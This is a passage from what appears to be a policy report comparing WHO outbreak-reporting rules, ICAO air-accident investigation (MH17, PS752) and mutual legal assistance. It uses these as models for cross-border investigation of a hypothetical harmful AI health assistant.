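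When a government notifies WHO, WHO generally may not pass the information to other governments until certain conditions are met, such as confirmed international spread. This lets a country report a suspicion that turns out to be wrong without alarming its trading partners.

WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", which is an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The director-general first consults the government of the country where the event is happening. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, a committee of outside experts gives its view, but the director-general makes the final decision, even if the government objects. WHO then issues temporary recommendations, which are not binding.

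Governments face no penalty for breaking the Regulations. Countries in a dispute must negotiate. They may ask the director-general to help, and arbitration is available only if both have accepted it. Countries that overreact to an outbreak also face no penalty. Under Article 43, a state may go further than WHO advises if it has scientific grounds and no milder measure would work as well. If its measures seriously disrupt travel or trade, it must explain them to WHO within 48 hours, but WHO can only ask it to reconsider.

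### SARS, 2002 to 2003

The earliest known patient with severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) fell ill in Foshan, in China's Guangdong province, on 16 November 2002. The International Health Regulations then in force dated from 1969 and covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to tell WHO about a new disease.

Doctors took about two months to recognise that the illness was unusual, which is slow but not surprising for a pneumonia in winter. In late January experts investigated a cluster of cases and wrote a report. According to Huang (2004), in *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China*, officials had marked the report top secret, and for three days nobody with permission to open it was available at the provincial health bureau. Hospitals then received a bulletin, but the public heard nothing, because Chinese rules treated such diseases as state secrets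 until the health ministry announced them.

WHO learned of the outbreak on 10 February 2003, when its Beijing office received an email about a strange disease that had supposedly killed more than 100 people in Guangdong. The next day the Chinese government reported about 300 cases and five deaths. Ten days later a doctor from Guangdong, already ill, checked into a hotel in Hong Kong. Guests who caught the virus there carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

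Officials kept withholding information after the disease became public. WHO's experts could not visit Guangdong until early April. In Beijing, the official count left out patients in military hospitals until a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists about them. On 20 April the government raised the city's count from 37 to 339, and the health minister and the mayor lost their posts. By the time the epidemic ended that summer, about 8,100 people had fallen ill and 774 had died.

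SARS therefore involved roughly ten weeks of slow recognition, two weeks of slow reporting inside China and another ten weeks in which the authorities knew much more than they disclosed. The 2005 revision of the Regulations responded to the last two problems by extending the duty to report to any dangerous event, whatever the disease, and letting WHO act on unofficial reports like the email.

### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

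In West Africa, the longest delay before Guinea announced the Ebola outbreak came from failing to recognise the disease. WHO traced the epidemic to a small boy in Meliandou, a village in Guinea, who fell ill on 26 December 2013. Doctors in the region had little experience of Ebola, and its early symptoms look like those of malaria or cholera. A local health worker raised the alarm on 24 January, but the officials who investigated suspected cholera. In March, the health ministry and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières heard about a cluster of mysterious deaths. A French laboratory identified Ebola on 21 March, and Guinea announced it the following day.

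After that, the slowest decision was WHO's own. Médecins Sans Frontières called the epidemic unprecedented at the end of March and out of control in June, but WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August. The Associated Press later published internal emails in which WHO officials discussed a declaration in June and worried that it would anger African governments and hurt their economies. The fear of restrictions that discourages governments from reporting outbreaks had also affected WHO, which receives their reports. The epidemic eventually caused more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths.

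### COVID-19, December 2019 to January 2020

The Chinese authorities originally dated the first known case of COVID-19 to 8 December 2019, although later research has questioned that date. On 27 December Zhang Jixian, a doctor at a Wuhan hospital, reported several patients with unexplained pneumonia. On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals an urgent notice, which leaked online, and the next day it announced 27 cases.

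This was fast compared with SARS. But WHO learned of the outbreak from the city's website and from ProMED, a service where doctors and scientists share news of outbreaks, rather than from a notification by the Chinese government. WHO asked for verification on 1 January and received information on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit had passed.

After admitting the outbreak, China withheld facts about the virus. Chinese laboratories had sequenced its genome in the first days of January, but health officials restricted publication of the sequence, which other countries needed to build tests. On 11 January a team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai released a sequence on an open website without official approval, and the government sent sequences to WHO a day later. Officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. By then, police had reprimanded Li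 Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor, for warning his colleagues.

Even a few days' delay mattered because infections were growing so quickly. In *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020) simulated the epidemic with the same controls starting earlier. They found that China would have had 66% fewer cases if the controls had started one week earlier, and 95% fewer if they had started three weeks earlier. These figures describe earlier action, so they apply to earlier reporting only if governments would have acted on the report at once. Many governments outside China did little for weeks after WHO declared an emergency on 30 January.

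### Ebola in the Congo, 2026

The Democratic Republic of the Congo has more experience with Ebola than any other country, yet in 2026 it also found an outbreak late. The Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the better-known Ebola virus, caused the outbreak, and it had no approved vaccine or treatment. By 17 November WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths.

The earliest known suspected case in *WHO (2026)*'s first notice on the outbreak is a health worker who developed symptoms on 24 April. On 5 May WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the north-eastern province of Ituri, where four health workers had died within four days. A response team investigated on 13 May. The provincial laboratory had tested 20 samples with the usual Ebola kit, which is designed for a different species of the virus, and all were negative. Samples then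 went to the national laboratory in Kinshasa, which identified the Bundibugyo species on 15 May. The government declared an outbreak that day.

The outbreak had probably begun long before. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) cites a Red Cross report that a series of deaths had frightened people in Mongbwalu since 30 March. The deaths followed a funeral at which mourners had moved a body from one coffin to another. Nobody can now prove that everyone who died had Ebola. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that WHO experts used social media posts to reconstruct how the virus had spread in May.

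Two kinds of evidence suggest that the outbreak began in February. In *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) simulated the outbreak with a branching process, in which each patient infects a random number of others. The researchers fitted the model to three possible death counts and found that a jump from animals to people in mid to late February was plausible, while one in late April could hardly have caused so many deaths so soon. In August, WHO's regional director for Africa said that genetic sequencing also suggested a start as early as February, and that doctors had mistaken several early infections for malaria and typhus.

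The Congolese government seems to have been slow to find the disease, but there is little sign that it hid the outbreak. When WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) announced an emergency on 17 May, the director-general thanked the Congo and Uganda, which had confirmed two imported cases, for their "frankness". He declared the emergency after consulting both governments but before the expert committee met, which the Regulations allow when the governments agree.

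The government could still have reported sooner. Four health workers had died of an unknown illness within four days, which was both serious and unexpected, so the answer to two of the questions was yes. On that reading, the country had to notify WHO within about three days of the news reaching Kinshasa, whatever the laboratory found. WHO's first notice shows that its staff were still following up with both countries about the official notifications after the emergency had been declared. The paperwork did not delay WHO, which could already work from the alert of 5 May.

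### How long outbreaks usually go unreported

The table gives the interval between the earliest known or estimated case and the first official public notice.

| Outbreak | Earliest case | Public notice | Gap | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 16 November 2002 | 11 February 2003 | 12 weeks | Slow recognition, then secrecy |
| Ebola, West Africa | 26 December 2013 | 22 March 2014 | 12 weeks | Confusion with other diseases |
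| COVID-19 | 8 December 2019 (disputed) | 31 December 2019 | 3 weeks | Slow recognition |
| Ebola, Congo | Mid to late February 2026 (estimate) | 15 May 2026 | 11 to 13 weeks | Confusion with other diseases, wrong test |

These outbreaks were unusually harmful, partly because they went undetected for so long at the start. Ordinary outbreaks come to light sooner. Chan, Brewer and colleagues (2010), in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, went through every outbreak bulletin that WHO published between 1996 and 2009 and estimated when each outbreak began, when someone discovered it and when the public first heard. Over the period, the typical time from an outbreak's start to its discovery fell from about a month to about two weeks, and the typical time to public notice fell from about 40 days to 19. In their statistical model, the chance that an undiscovered outbreak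 would be discovered on any given day rose by about 7% a year, and the chance that an outbreak not yet public would become public rose by about 6% a year.

The improvement is encouraging, but the sample includes only outbreaks that reached WHO's bulletin, so it misses any that a government hid successfully or that nobody noticed. The study also cannot show how much of the change came from the 2005 Regulations, since the internet spread during the same years.

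Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target*, reviewed 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda against a target of seven days to detect a threat, one day to notify the public health authorities and seven days to complete the first response. Officials met the one-day limit for notification in about seven out of ten events, but detected only about half of the threats within a week. Only about a quarter of the events met all three limits. Health workers usually reported threats quickly once they had recognised them, but the countries took part voluntarily, so the study is weak evidence about governments that want to hide an outbreak.

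### Omicron and the cost of honesty

In November 2021, South Africa reported a new COVID-19 variant about as quickly as a country can. The earliest confirmed infection known to WHO at the time came from a sample taken on 9 November. South African scientists, who ran one of the world's best sequencing networks, spotted the variant's many mutations, and the country told WHO on 24 November. The scientists announced it publicly the next day, and WHO named it Omicron on 26 November.

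The United Kingdom announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries within hours of South Africa's public announcement of the Omicron variant. The EU and the United States followed a day later, and the American restrictions covered eight countries. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill at detecting variants. Dutch researchers then found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, which showed that the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it.

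Countries have reason to fear the economic losses that can follow when they report an outbreak. Cholera cost Peru an estimated $770 million in 1991, largely through lost food exports and tourism. A health minister who suspects an outbreak must weigh a certain and immediate loss at home against a benefit that goes mostly to people in other countries.

The longer a government could keep an outbreak secret, the stronger this temptation is. Suppose restrictions would cost a country $10 million a day and would end on the same date whenever they began. If outsiders would discover the outbreak in 20 days anyway, reporting it today costs the country an extra $200 million. If they would discover it in two days, reporting today costs only an extra $20 million, and earlier help from abroad may be worth more than that. Hiding an outbreak also lets it grow, so a government that cares about its people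 has a strong reason to report in either case.

In 2026 the punishment for reporting an outbreak again came quickly. WHO advised every country against closing borders or restricting travel, and warned that such measures push people towards unmonitored crossings. On 18 May, one day after WHO's declaration, the United States barred certain foreigners who had recently been in the Congo, Uganda or South Sudan, according to CDC's *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States* (2026). WHO had reported no cases in South Sudan in its declaration. Polity's *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) describes how some airlines then changed their operations. KLM cancelled its flights to Entebbe, Uganda's main airport, because the restrictions also applied to its crews.

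The Congolese health minister, Roger Kamba, called the bans "discriminatory" in June, though The Washington Times (2026) reports that he also admitted his country's first response had been inadequate. African health leaders warned that the American measures could undermine efforts to control the outbreak, according to Gwarisa's *Africa Pushes Back Against US Travel Ban Linked to Ebola*.

Governments have some good reasons to impose bans. They answer to their own citizens, early information about a new threat is always poor, and delaying its arrival by even a week or two might give hospitals time to prepare. The Regulations allow governments to rely on available information when scientific evidence is insufficient. But a government loses little from its own ban, so it has no strong reason to check whether a narrower measure would work.

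The 2026 case does not fit the complaint perfectly, because restrictions would probably have followed even if the Congo had said nothing. Uganda found the virus on 15 May, in a patient admitted to hospital four days earlier, and the Regulations require countries to tell WHO about imported cases within 24 hours where practicable. A government cannot hide Ebola for long when a neighbouring country has a good laboratory. Omicron is a better example of a country facing restrictions because of its own report, since nobody else had yet recognised the variant.

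### Penalties, protection and independent surveillance

Punishing governments that report late would be the simplest remedy, and it might have changed the behaviour of officials in Guangdong in 2003 or Beijing in January 2020, who knew more than they disclosed. But in Guinea and the Congo, most of the delay came before the national government understood what it was facing, and a fine would have taken money from the health systems that had failed to detect the disease. Penalties can also make concealment worse, because once a government has missed the deadline, reporting brings the fine while each further day of silence adds no penalty. A fine would also be hard to collect from a sovereign state.

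Protecting countries that report early deals with the incentive more directly. One way would be to limit travel bans by giving WHO or an arbitrator the power to rule that a ban breaks Article 43. Governments have refused to accept this, and the countries that impose bans are often the ones that would have to agree. Another would be to pay a country automatically when it reports early and suffers restrictions. Many governments already compensate farmers for animals slaughtered to stop an infection, partly so that farmers will report sick herds.

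In 2017 the World Bank tried automatic payments by launching the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, funded partly through bonds whose buyers would lose money if an outbreak passed certain thresholds. For Ebola, those thresholds included at least 20 deaths in a second country. The Congo's epidemic of 2018 to 2020 killed more than 2,200 people, but nearly all of them were in the Congo, so the bonds did not pay out. For COVID-19 the facility released about $196 million in April 2020, when the disease had already reached most of the world. These payments depended on an outbreak spreading, whereas a payment meant to encourage honesty would have to come at the first credible report and would sometimes be made for false alarms.

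Independent surveillance can alert WHO to an outbreak even when a government does not report it. WHO learned about SARS from an email, about COVID-19 from a website and about the 2026 outbreak from an alert before the laboratory had identified the cause. Faster outside detection also reduces what a government loses by reporting honestly, as the arithmetic above suggests. But rumours about deaths in Mongbwalu circulated for weeks because nobody could confirm them without taking samples, and the local laboratory had the wrong test. Armed conflict in Ituri also restricted the movement of surveillance teams. Software that scans the news can help WHO decide where to ask, but it cannot replace a nearby laboratory able to recognise a rare virus.

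Countries could get more from outside reports by letting WHO publish them sooner. In 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19 at the request of WHO's members, recommended that WHO be able to send experts at short notice and to publish information about outbreaks without a government's prior approval. This would have helped most with SARS and the first weeks of COVID-19. But governments might share less information with WHO in private if they expected WHO to publish it the next day.

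In the 2014 and 2026 outbreaks, money for local laboratories and health workers would probably have saved more time than any change to the legal duties. It would also help countries whose governments intend to report.

### What countries agreed to change

The United States proposed some of the toughest changes. In January 2022 it asked to let WHO act on unofficial reports without first consulting the government concerned, and to give governments 48 hours to accept WHO's offer of help. Other countries added hundreds of proposals. WHO's *Proposed amendments and technical recommendations* (2023) sets them out alongside an expert committee's advice.

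The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's members vote, adopted a much smaller package on 1 June 2024. WHO must still consult the government and seek verification first. If a government turns down WHO's help, the Regulations now say that WHO "should", rather than "may", warn other countries in serious cases. Negotiators rejected a proposal for an early alert covering events that fall short of an emergency. They added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for diseases that threaten to overwhelm health systems in several countries. In May 2026 the director-general decided that the Ebola outbreak did not reach that level.

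Each country must also name a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. A new financing mechanism, which has no fund of its own, is meant to help poorer countries find money for this work. The United States and the EU had wanted a body to check compliance, but African states preferred a cooperative model, which the Assembly chose. Under the text, the new committee of member states must work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" way.

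These amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, but eleven states rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said they needed parliamentary approval first and would withdraw their rejections once they had it. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, objected mainly to what they saw as interference with their sovereignty. The older text still applies to states that rejected the new one, so WHO could declare a pandemic emergency, a legal category that some governments do not recognise.

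The United States, WHO's largest funder, left the organisation itself in January 2026. The Regulations allow non-members to take part but do not specify what happens to a member that leaves. For many governments that report outbreaks, American travel restrictions matter most, and the United States is now outside the organisation that could ask it to reconsider them.

A separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, goes further towards rewarding countries for what they share. The Assembly adopted it in May 2025 but left the central bargain to an annex on pathogen samples. The idea addresses a dispute from 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending bird flu virus samples to WHO's laboratories. It objected that foreign companies used such samples to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. Under the agreement, countries would share samples and genetic sequences quickly. In a pandemic, participating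 manufacturers would aim to set aside 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests for WHO to distribute, at least half of it as a donation.

Negotiators disagreed mainly about how firmly to tie access to sequences to the sharing of benefits. Companies and many richer states want fast access with few conditions, while many poorer states want contracts that oblige anyone who uses a sequence to share the benefits. Publishing a sequence freely, as Zhang Yongzhen did in January 2020, helps scientists fastest but leaves a country with nothing to bargain with. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

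Even a finished annex would reward sharing samples, not early warning, and it would not compensate airlines or exporters for lost business. It would also have done little for the Congo in 2026, because the 20% target applies only in a pandemic emergency, WHO ruled that this outbreak was not one, and there was no approved Bundibugyo vaccine to set aside.

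## Air accidents: one country leads and others take part

A government can rarely hide an airliner crash, so the rules on air accidents deal mostly with who investigates. They appear in Annex 13 to the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation, better known as the Chicago Convention. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency, adopted the annex in 1951 and has amended it many times since.

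The current edition of ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) contains binding standards and non-binding recommendations, though a state can depart from most of the standards if it tells ICAO. But the Chicago Convention itself requires a state to hold an inquiry after a fatal accident to a foreign aircraft on its territory, let the aircraft's country of registration send observers, and give that country the findings.

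### Who leads and who takes part

The state where the accident happened must open and lead the investigation. It must also guard the wreckage and notify, "with a minimum of delay", the other countries that have a formal role, even if it does not yet have all the details. Its investigators must be independent of the national aviation regulator, because the regulator's own mistakes may have contributed to the crash.

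Up to four other countries can take part fully: the aircraft's country of registration, the airline's home country, and the countries of the companies that designed and assembled the aircraft. One country often fills several of these roles. Flight MH17, for instance, was a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777, so Malaysia filled the first two and the United States the other two.

Each of these states may appoint an accredited representative, who can visit the site, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, attend the read-out of the flight recorders and join the discussions about causes. The representatives can bring advisers from the airline and the manufacturer, so Boeing's engineers can help investigate crashes of Boeing aircraft under the supervision of an American official. The company has an interest in the outcome, but nobody else knows the aircraft as well, and the lead state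 stays in control of the inquiry.

Countries whose citizens died or suffered serious injuries have weaker rights. Each can send an expert, who can visit the site, see the facts that the lead state has approved for public release, hear about progress and receive the final report. The expert has no right to examine the evidence or join the analysis. These limits make sense if the aim is to find a technical cause, since a country may lose many citizens in a crash without knowing anything about the aircraft. As a result, the country that lost the most citizens may have almost no influence over the inquiry.

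The lead state can hand all or part of the investigation to another state by mutual agreement. If it neither investigates nor delegates, the states with a full role can ask to take over. If the lead state does not reply within 30 days, those states should go ahead with whatever information they have. They gain no right to enter the crash site, so this is a weak remedy against a government determined to keep control.

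The lead state must send a preliminary report to the participating states within 30 days, and also to ICAO unless the aircraft was very small. Publishing this report is only recommended, for accidents that attract great public attention. The participating states later have 30 days to comment on a draft of the final report, or 60 if they ask for more time. The lead state must add their comments to the text or, if the participating states prefer, attach them. It should publish the final report within twelve months if possible, and otherwise must publish an update on each anniversary of the accident.

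Annex 13 also covers near misses. It defines a serious incident as one with a high probability of an accident, and the difference between the two "lies only in the result". The state where a serious incident happens must investigate it if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg. A near collision between two airliners therefore requires an official investigation even if nobody is hurt.

### Causes, not blame

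Annex 13 states that the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. This is because a pilot who expects investigators to pass every word to a prosecutor may say nothing, and another crew may then make the same mistake. Investigators also ask why the training or the cockpit layout made a mistake likely, which a criminal court may not need to know.

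Police and courts can still pursue the people responsible, but they must do so separately from the safety investigation. Since both inquiries need the same evidence, the annex suggests compromises, such as having a court official carry the flight recorders to the laboratory so that they stay in the court's custody.

The lead state must normally keep certain records out of court and away from the public. These include cockpit voice recordings, witnesses' statements to the investigators, medical information, air traffic control recordings, and the investigators' analysis and drafts. A court can obtain one of these records only if an authority designated by the state finds that the court cannot establish an important disputed fact without it, and that the value of disclosure outweighs the harm to this investigation and later ones. The authority can consider whether the record points to gross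 negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent.

The final report is public and has no such protection, though ICAO recommends that states consider barring its use as evidence of blame. This separation can be hard on the families of the dead, who may wait years for a different body to tell them who was responsible.

### Two airliners, two investigators

Missiles brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 near Tehran in 2020. Annex 13 entitled Ukraine to lead the MH17 investigation and Iran to lead the PS752 investigation. Ukraine gave up the lead within a week, but Iran, whose own forces had shot down PS752, kept it.

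| | Flight MH17 | Flight PS752 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 17 July 2014, 298 dead | 8 January 2020, 176 dead |
| Lead investigator | Dutch Safety Board, from 23 July 2014 | Iran's civil aviation authority |
| Read-out of the recorders | Under way in the United Kingdom by 24 July 2014 | Began in Paris on 20 July 2020 |
| Preliminary reports | 9 September 2014 | 9 and 20 January 2020 |
| Final report | 13 October 2015 | 17 March 2021 |
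| Criminal trial | Dutch court; verdicts on 17 November 2022 | Iranian military court; sentences in April 2023 |
| ICAO Council | Case began in March 2022; Council found against Russia on 12 May 2025 | Case began on 8 January 2024; Council accepted jurisdiction on 17 March 2025 |
| International Court of Justice | Russia's appeal, 18 September 2025 | The affected states' own case, July 2023; Iran's appeal, 17 April 2025 |

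### MH17: the safety inquiry

Ukraine asked the Netherlands to take over the MH17 investigation because the flight had left from Amsterdam and many of the dead were Dutch, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Questions and answers concerning the investigation into flight MH17*. The transfer also removed a conflict of interest, because Ukraine was fighting the separatists who held the crash area and investigators would have to examine why it had let airliners fly over a war zone.

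Ten other countries, including Russia, contributed to the investigation. The crash site was too dangerous for the Dutch investigators to visit at first, so they worked from the recorders, radar data and satellite images. Separatists had held the recorders. On 21 July the separatists' prime minister, Borodai, telephoned a Russian number for advice on handling the crash and the "black box", according to the District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022).

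The Dutch Safety Board's *Crash MH17, 17 July 2014* gives the cause as a warhead from a Buk surface-to-air missile, which exploded above and to the left of the cockpit. Simulations traced the launch to an area of 320 square kilometres. The board did not narrow the area further because finding the exact launch point required forensic work outside its mandate.

The board did investigate why the aircraft was flying over a war zone, which mattered more for preventing another crash. On the day MH17 crashed, 160 airliners crossed eastern Ukraine before the authorities closed the airspace. The board concluded that Ukraine had already had sufficient reason to close it completely, and that countries at war rarely do so. A Ukrainian investigator might have found it harder to criticize their own government in this way.

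The recommendations that followed were not binding. In January 2020, Tehran's main airport stayed open after Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, and flight PS752 took off from it a few hours later.

### MH17: the joint criminal team

A joint investigation team handled the criminal case separately. Countries form such a team by signing an agreement that lets their police and prosecutors work on one case and share evidence directly, without a formal request for each item. Landelijk Parket's *Joint investigation into Flight MH17* (2014), a notice from the Dutch national prosecutor's office, reports that the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium and Ukraine signed the agreement on 7 August 2014, three weeks after the crash. Malaysia took part and later became the fifth member. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, had hosted the planning meeting.

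The team's members agreed on how to collect evidence in one country so that it would meet the legal standards of the others. Because Ukraine belonged to the team, Dutch and Australian police could work there alongside Ukrainian officers, and they kept a field office in the country until February 2022.

Ukraine's membership also gave the defence grounds to question the evidence, much of which came from or through Ukraine's security service. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service says the other members constantly checked the evidence and the results. The court accepted that the prosecutors had done their own investigation and openly identified material that came from the Ukrainians.

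The five countries then had to choose a court. In July 2015 Russia vetoed a proposal for a United Nations tribunal. According to the Government of the Netherlands, the five governments agreed that a Dutch prosecution was the most viable option. A treaty between the Netherlands and Ukraine supported the arrangement (text in Government of the Netherlands, 2018). Ukraine transferred its jurisdiction to the Netherlands, and the court held that this transfer was enough for it to try the case, whatever the victims' nationalities. The agreement settled which country's claim came first, which general international law does not do.

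On 17 November 2022 the court found that the missile had come from a field near the village of Pervomaiskyi. It convicted two Russians, Girkin and Dubinskiy, and a Ukrainian, Kharchenko, in their absence and sentenced them to life imprisonment. It acquitted a third Russian, Pulatov, the only one of the four who had sent lawyers. The District Court of The Hague (2022) also granted 306 compensation claims worth more than €16 million in total.

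Soldiers fighting for a state in an international war can be immune from prosecution for taking part. The court found that Russia had overall control of the separatists, which made the war international. But Russia denied any involvement with them, and the men denied being Russian soldiers, so the men could not claim this immunity.

The sentences had little practical effect on the three men because Russia refused to extradite its citizens, as The Moscow Times (2025) reports. The trial did produce a public judgment on evidence that defence lawyers had tested. In February 2023 the joint team reported that it had learned much about other people involved but lacked the evidence for new prosecutions.

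### PS752: Iran investigates itself

For three days after the crash of PS752, Iranian officials blamed a technical fault. Iran's first preliminary report, on 9 January 2020, described a fire on board but did not mention a missile. On 11 January Iran admitted that its air defences had shot the aircraft down by mistake. Its second preliminary report, on 20 January, confirmed that two missiles had been launched at the aircraft.

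Annex 13 requires the lead state to have the flight recorders read "without delay", and advises a state without the equipment to use another country's. Iran lacked the equipment, and in March its delegate to ICAO said that the recorders would go to Ukraine. They stayed in Iran until July, a delay Iran blamed partly on the pandemic. French specialists read them in Paris more than six months after the crash. For MH17, specialists began work on the recorders within a week, although an armed group had held them.

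Iran's final report blamed a missile operator who mistook the airliner for a hostile target after the unit's crew moved it and failed to realign its radar. Canada and Ukraine objected that the report did not explain the failures behind the operator's mistake, including the decision to keep the airspace open. Iran was running the inquiry, and its own senior officials had made those decisions.

Iran issued preliminary reports within the 30 days set by Annex 13, while the Dutch Safety Board took almost eight weeks. Iran also finished its whole inquiry in 14 months, against the board's 15. But Iran's investigators were not independent of the armed forces, and the deadlines in Annex 13 could not change that.

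Many of the people on board were Canadian citizens or residents. Canada had the limited rights of a state whose citizens had died, while Ukraine could take part fully because the aircraft and the airline were Ukrainian. Neither country could collect evidence in Iran without Iran's permission. An Iranian military court sentenced ten members of the armed forces, but no joint team like the one in Ukraine checked the evidence.

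### Claims against Russia and Iran

A safety inquiry does not decide whether a state broke international law. Governments took that question to ICAO's Council, a body of 36 elected member states that can rule on disputes under the Chicago Convention. Countries that join the Convention cannot opt out of this procedure, whereas the nuclear notification convention lets its members opt out of having disputes go to court. Both cases rely on Article 3 *bis*, which says states must not use weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

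Australia and the Netherlands brought the MH17 case. The French Foreign Ministry's *ICAO Council vote on the downing of flight MH17* (2025) notes that the Council found in May 2025 that Russia had broken the rule, and that it had never gone so far before. The Council adopted its formal decision on 30 June, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice, arguing that the Convention does not apply to armed conflict and that investigators had ignored Russian evidence.

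Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom pursued Iran under two treaties. PS752 Justice's *Chronology of Justice*, a timeline from the victims' families, covers both cases. In December 2022 the four states requested arbitration under the 1971 Montreal Convention on attacks against civil aircraft. The parties failed to organise the arbitration within six months, which allowed the four states to go to the International Court of Justice in July 2023. They took their separate complaint under Article 3 *bis* to ICAO in January 2024.

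The four states alleged that Iran refused to negotiate and treated the matter as resolved, according to Iran's application published by the International Court of Justice (2025). Iran objected that the ICAO Council had no jurisdiction, lost, and appealed to the Court, which paused the ICAO case. In March 2026, more than six years after the crash, the four states filed their written reply to the appeal, and the judges had not yet considered whether Iran broke the law.

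The families had more success in changing the rules. On 27 March 2026 the Council adopted an amendment to Annex 13 that takes effect in November 2028. ICAO explained that, after suspected attacks, some countries had stopped safety investigations or handed them entirely to other organisations. New guidance suggests that a state with a conflict of interest delegate the inquiry, or invite ICAO or third countries to observe it.

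The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), which supported the amendment, describes delegation as voluntary. The amendment would therefore not have forced Iran to hand over the investigation of PS752. It would have given other governments an agreed text to cite if Iran refused, and that may matter to a state that cares about its standing in aviation. Compulsory delegation would be more effective, but governments would first have to agree on who decides that a conflict exists, and a state that controls the wreckage could still refuse to release it.

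### An AI failure has no single crash site

Annex 13's rule for which country leads an investigation depends on the accident happening in one place. The imagined health assistant poisoned people in thirty countries, so thirty governments could each claim to lead. Since 26 November 2026 the annex has also covered certain remotely piloted aircraft. The evidence now includes the pilot's ground station and the data link, which may be in a different country from the crash, but the crash itself still happens in one place.

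When an accident happens outside any state's territory, such as on the high seas, the annex has the aircraft's country of registration investigate. AI models have no such registration, but the developer's home state would be the obvious substitute. The United States would then investigate the health assistant, with the staff and training records close at hand.

It would also put the United States in a milder version of Iran's position. The American government did not cause the overdoses, but it might want to protect a successful company, and it has already refused to help France investigate X. If governments copied Annex 13's ranking, France, Kenya and most of the other affected countries would see only what the American investigators chose to release. An existing rule in the annex could soften this by letting any state that provides information, facilities or experts at the lead's request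 appoint an accredited representative. Hospital records from Nairobi or Paris would be important evidence, so Kenya and France could gain a place in the inquiry by sharing them.

The location of the evidence also affects who controls it. When an aircraft crashes, the wreckage and recorders normally end up in the country that leads the investigation. After an AI failure, the victims' countries have little more than screenshots and medical files. The developer holds the model, the logs and the training records, and can alter or delete them as part of its normal business. A rule like Annex 13's duty to guard the wreckage would have to apply to the company from the moment it learned of the harm. At present, outside investigators, such as those OpenAI let in after the Hugging Face break-in, need the developer's permission.

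Investigators can put the same question to a saved version of an AI model thousands of times, whereas they cannot fly a crashed aircraft again. Several countries could also each test an identical copy of the model, instead of competing for custody of a single flight recorder. But the model is the developer's most valuable secret, so the developer would probably insist that foreign investigators test it on the developer's own machines.

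Aviation's protection for witnesses would suit AI companies fairly well. An engineer might explain more readily why nobody caught the faulty update if the explanation could not easily become evidence in thirty countries' courts. The protection hinders aviation prosecutors relatively little, because they can usually seek the underlying facts from the original source. But for a French prosecutor investigating the health assistant, that source would be in California or Dublin. Protecting the inquiry's records could then leave the prosecutor with almost nothing, unless the protection covered only testimony and opinions and the lead state agreed to pass on the logs.

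## Evidence held abroad: how mutual legal assistance works and why it is slow

A French prosecutor who wants records from a company in California has to request them through mutual legal assistance. The American authorities then use their own powers to collect the records. *Mutual Legal Assistance Obligations* (2022) contrasts this with older attempts by states to enforce their laws inside other countries. States help on the understanding that others will help them in return, according to *What is MLA?*, a handbook from PILON, a network of law officers in the Pacific islands. They may rely on national laws, treaties between two countries or wider conventions.

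The first American mutual legal assistance treaty, with Switzerland, took effect in 1977. *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the treaties worked fairly well until people around the world began using American internet services and police in their countries began requesting the data. More than half of criminal investigations now involve a request for electronic evidence in another country, according to a study by two EU agencies reported in The Brussels Times' *Europol warns sharp rise in data requests exposes fragility of global evidence* (2026).

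### One request from Paris to California

Suppose three people in Lyon died after following the imagined health assistant's advice on blood thinners, and a French prosecutor is investigating involuntary manslaughter. The prosecutor wants the company's test results for the update, the engineers' messages about it, and one patient's conversation with the assistant.

The prosecutor must first write the request. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2022) lists what it should contain: who is investigating, the text of the law and its penalty, the alleged facts, and how the evidence relates to the offence. A request for a search must also describe the place and the items precisely. Describing the items is difficult in an AI case, because an outsider does not know which tests the company ran or what it called them.

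The request then goes to the French justice ministry, France's "central authority" for these matters. The ministry forwards it to its American counterpart, the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, which cannot act on a treaty request that arrives any other way. Countries without a treaty can also ask for help, and the United States may provide it as a courtesy.

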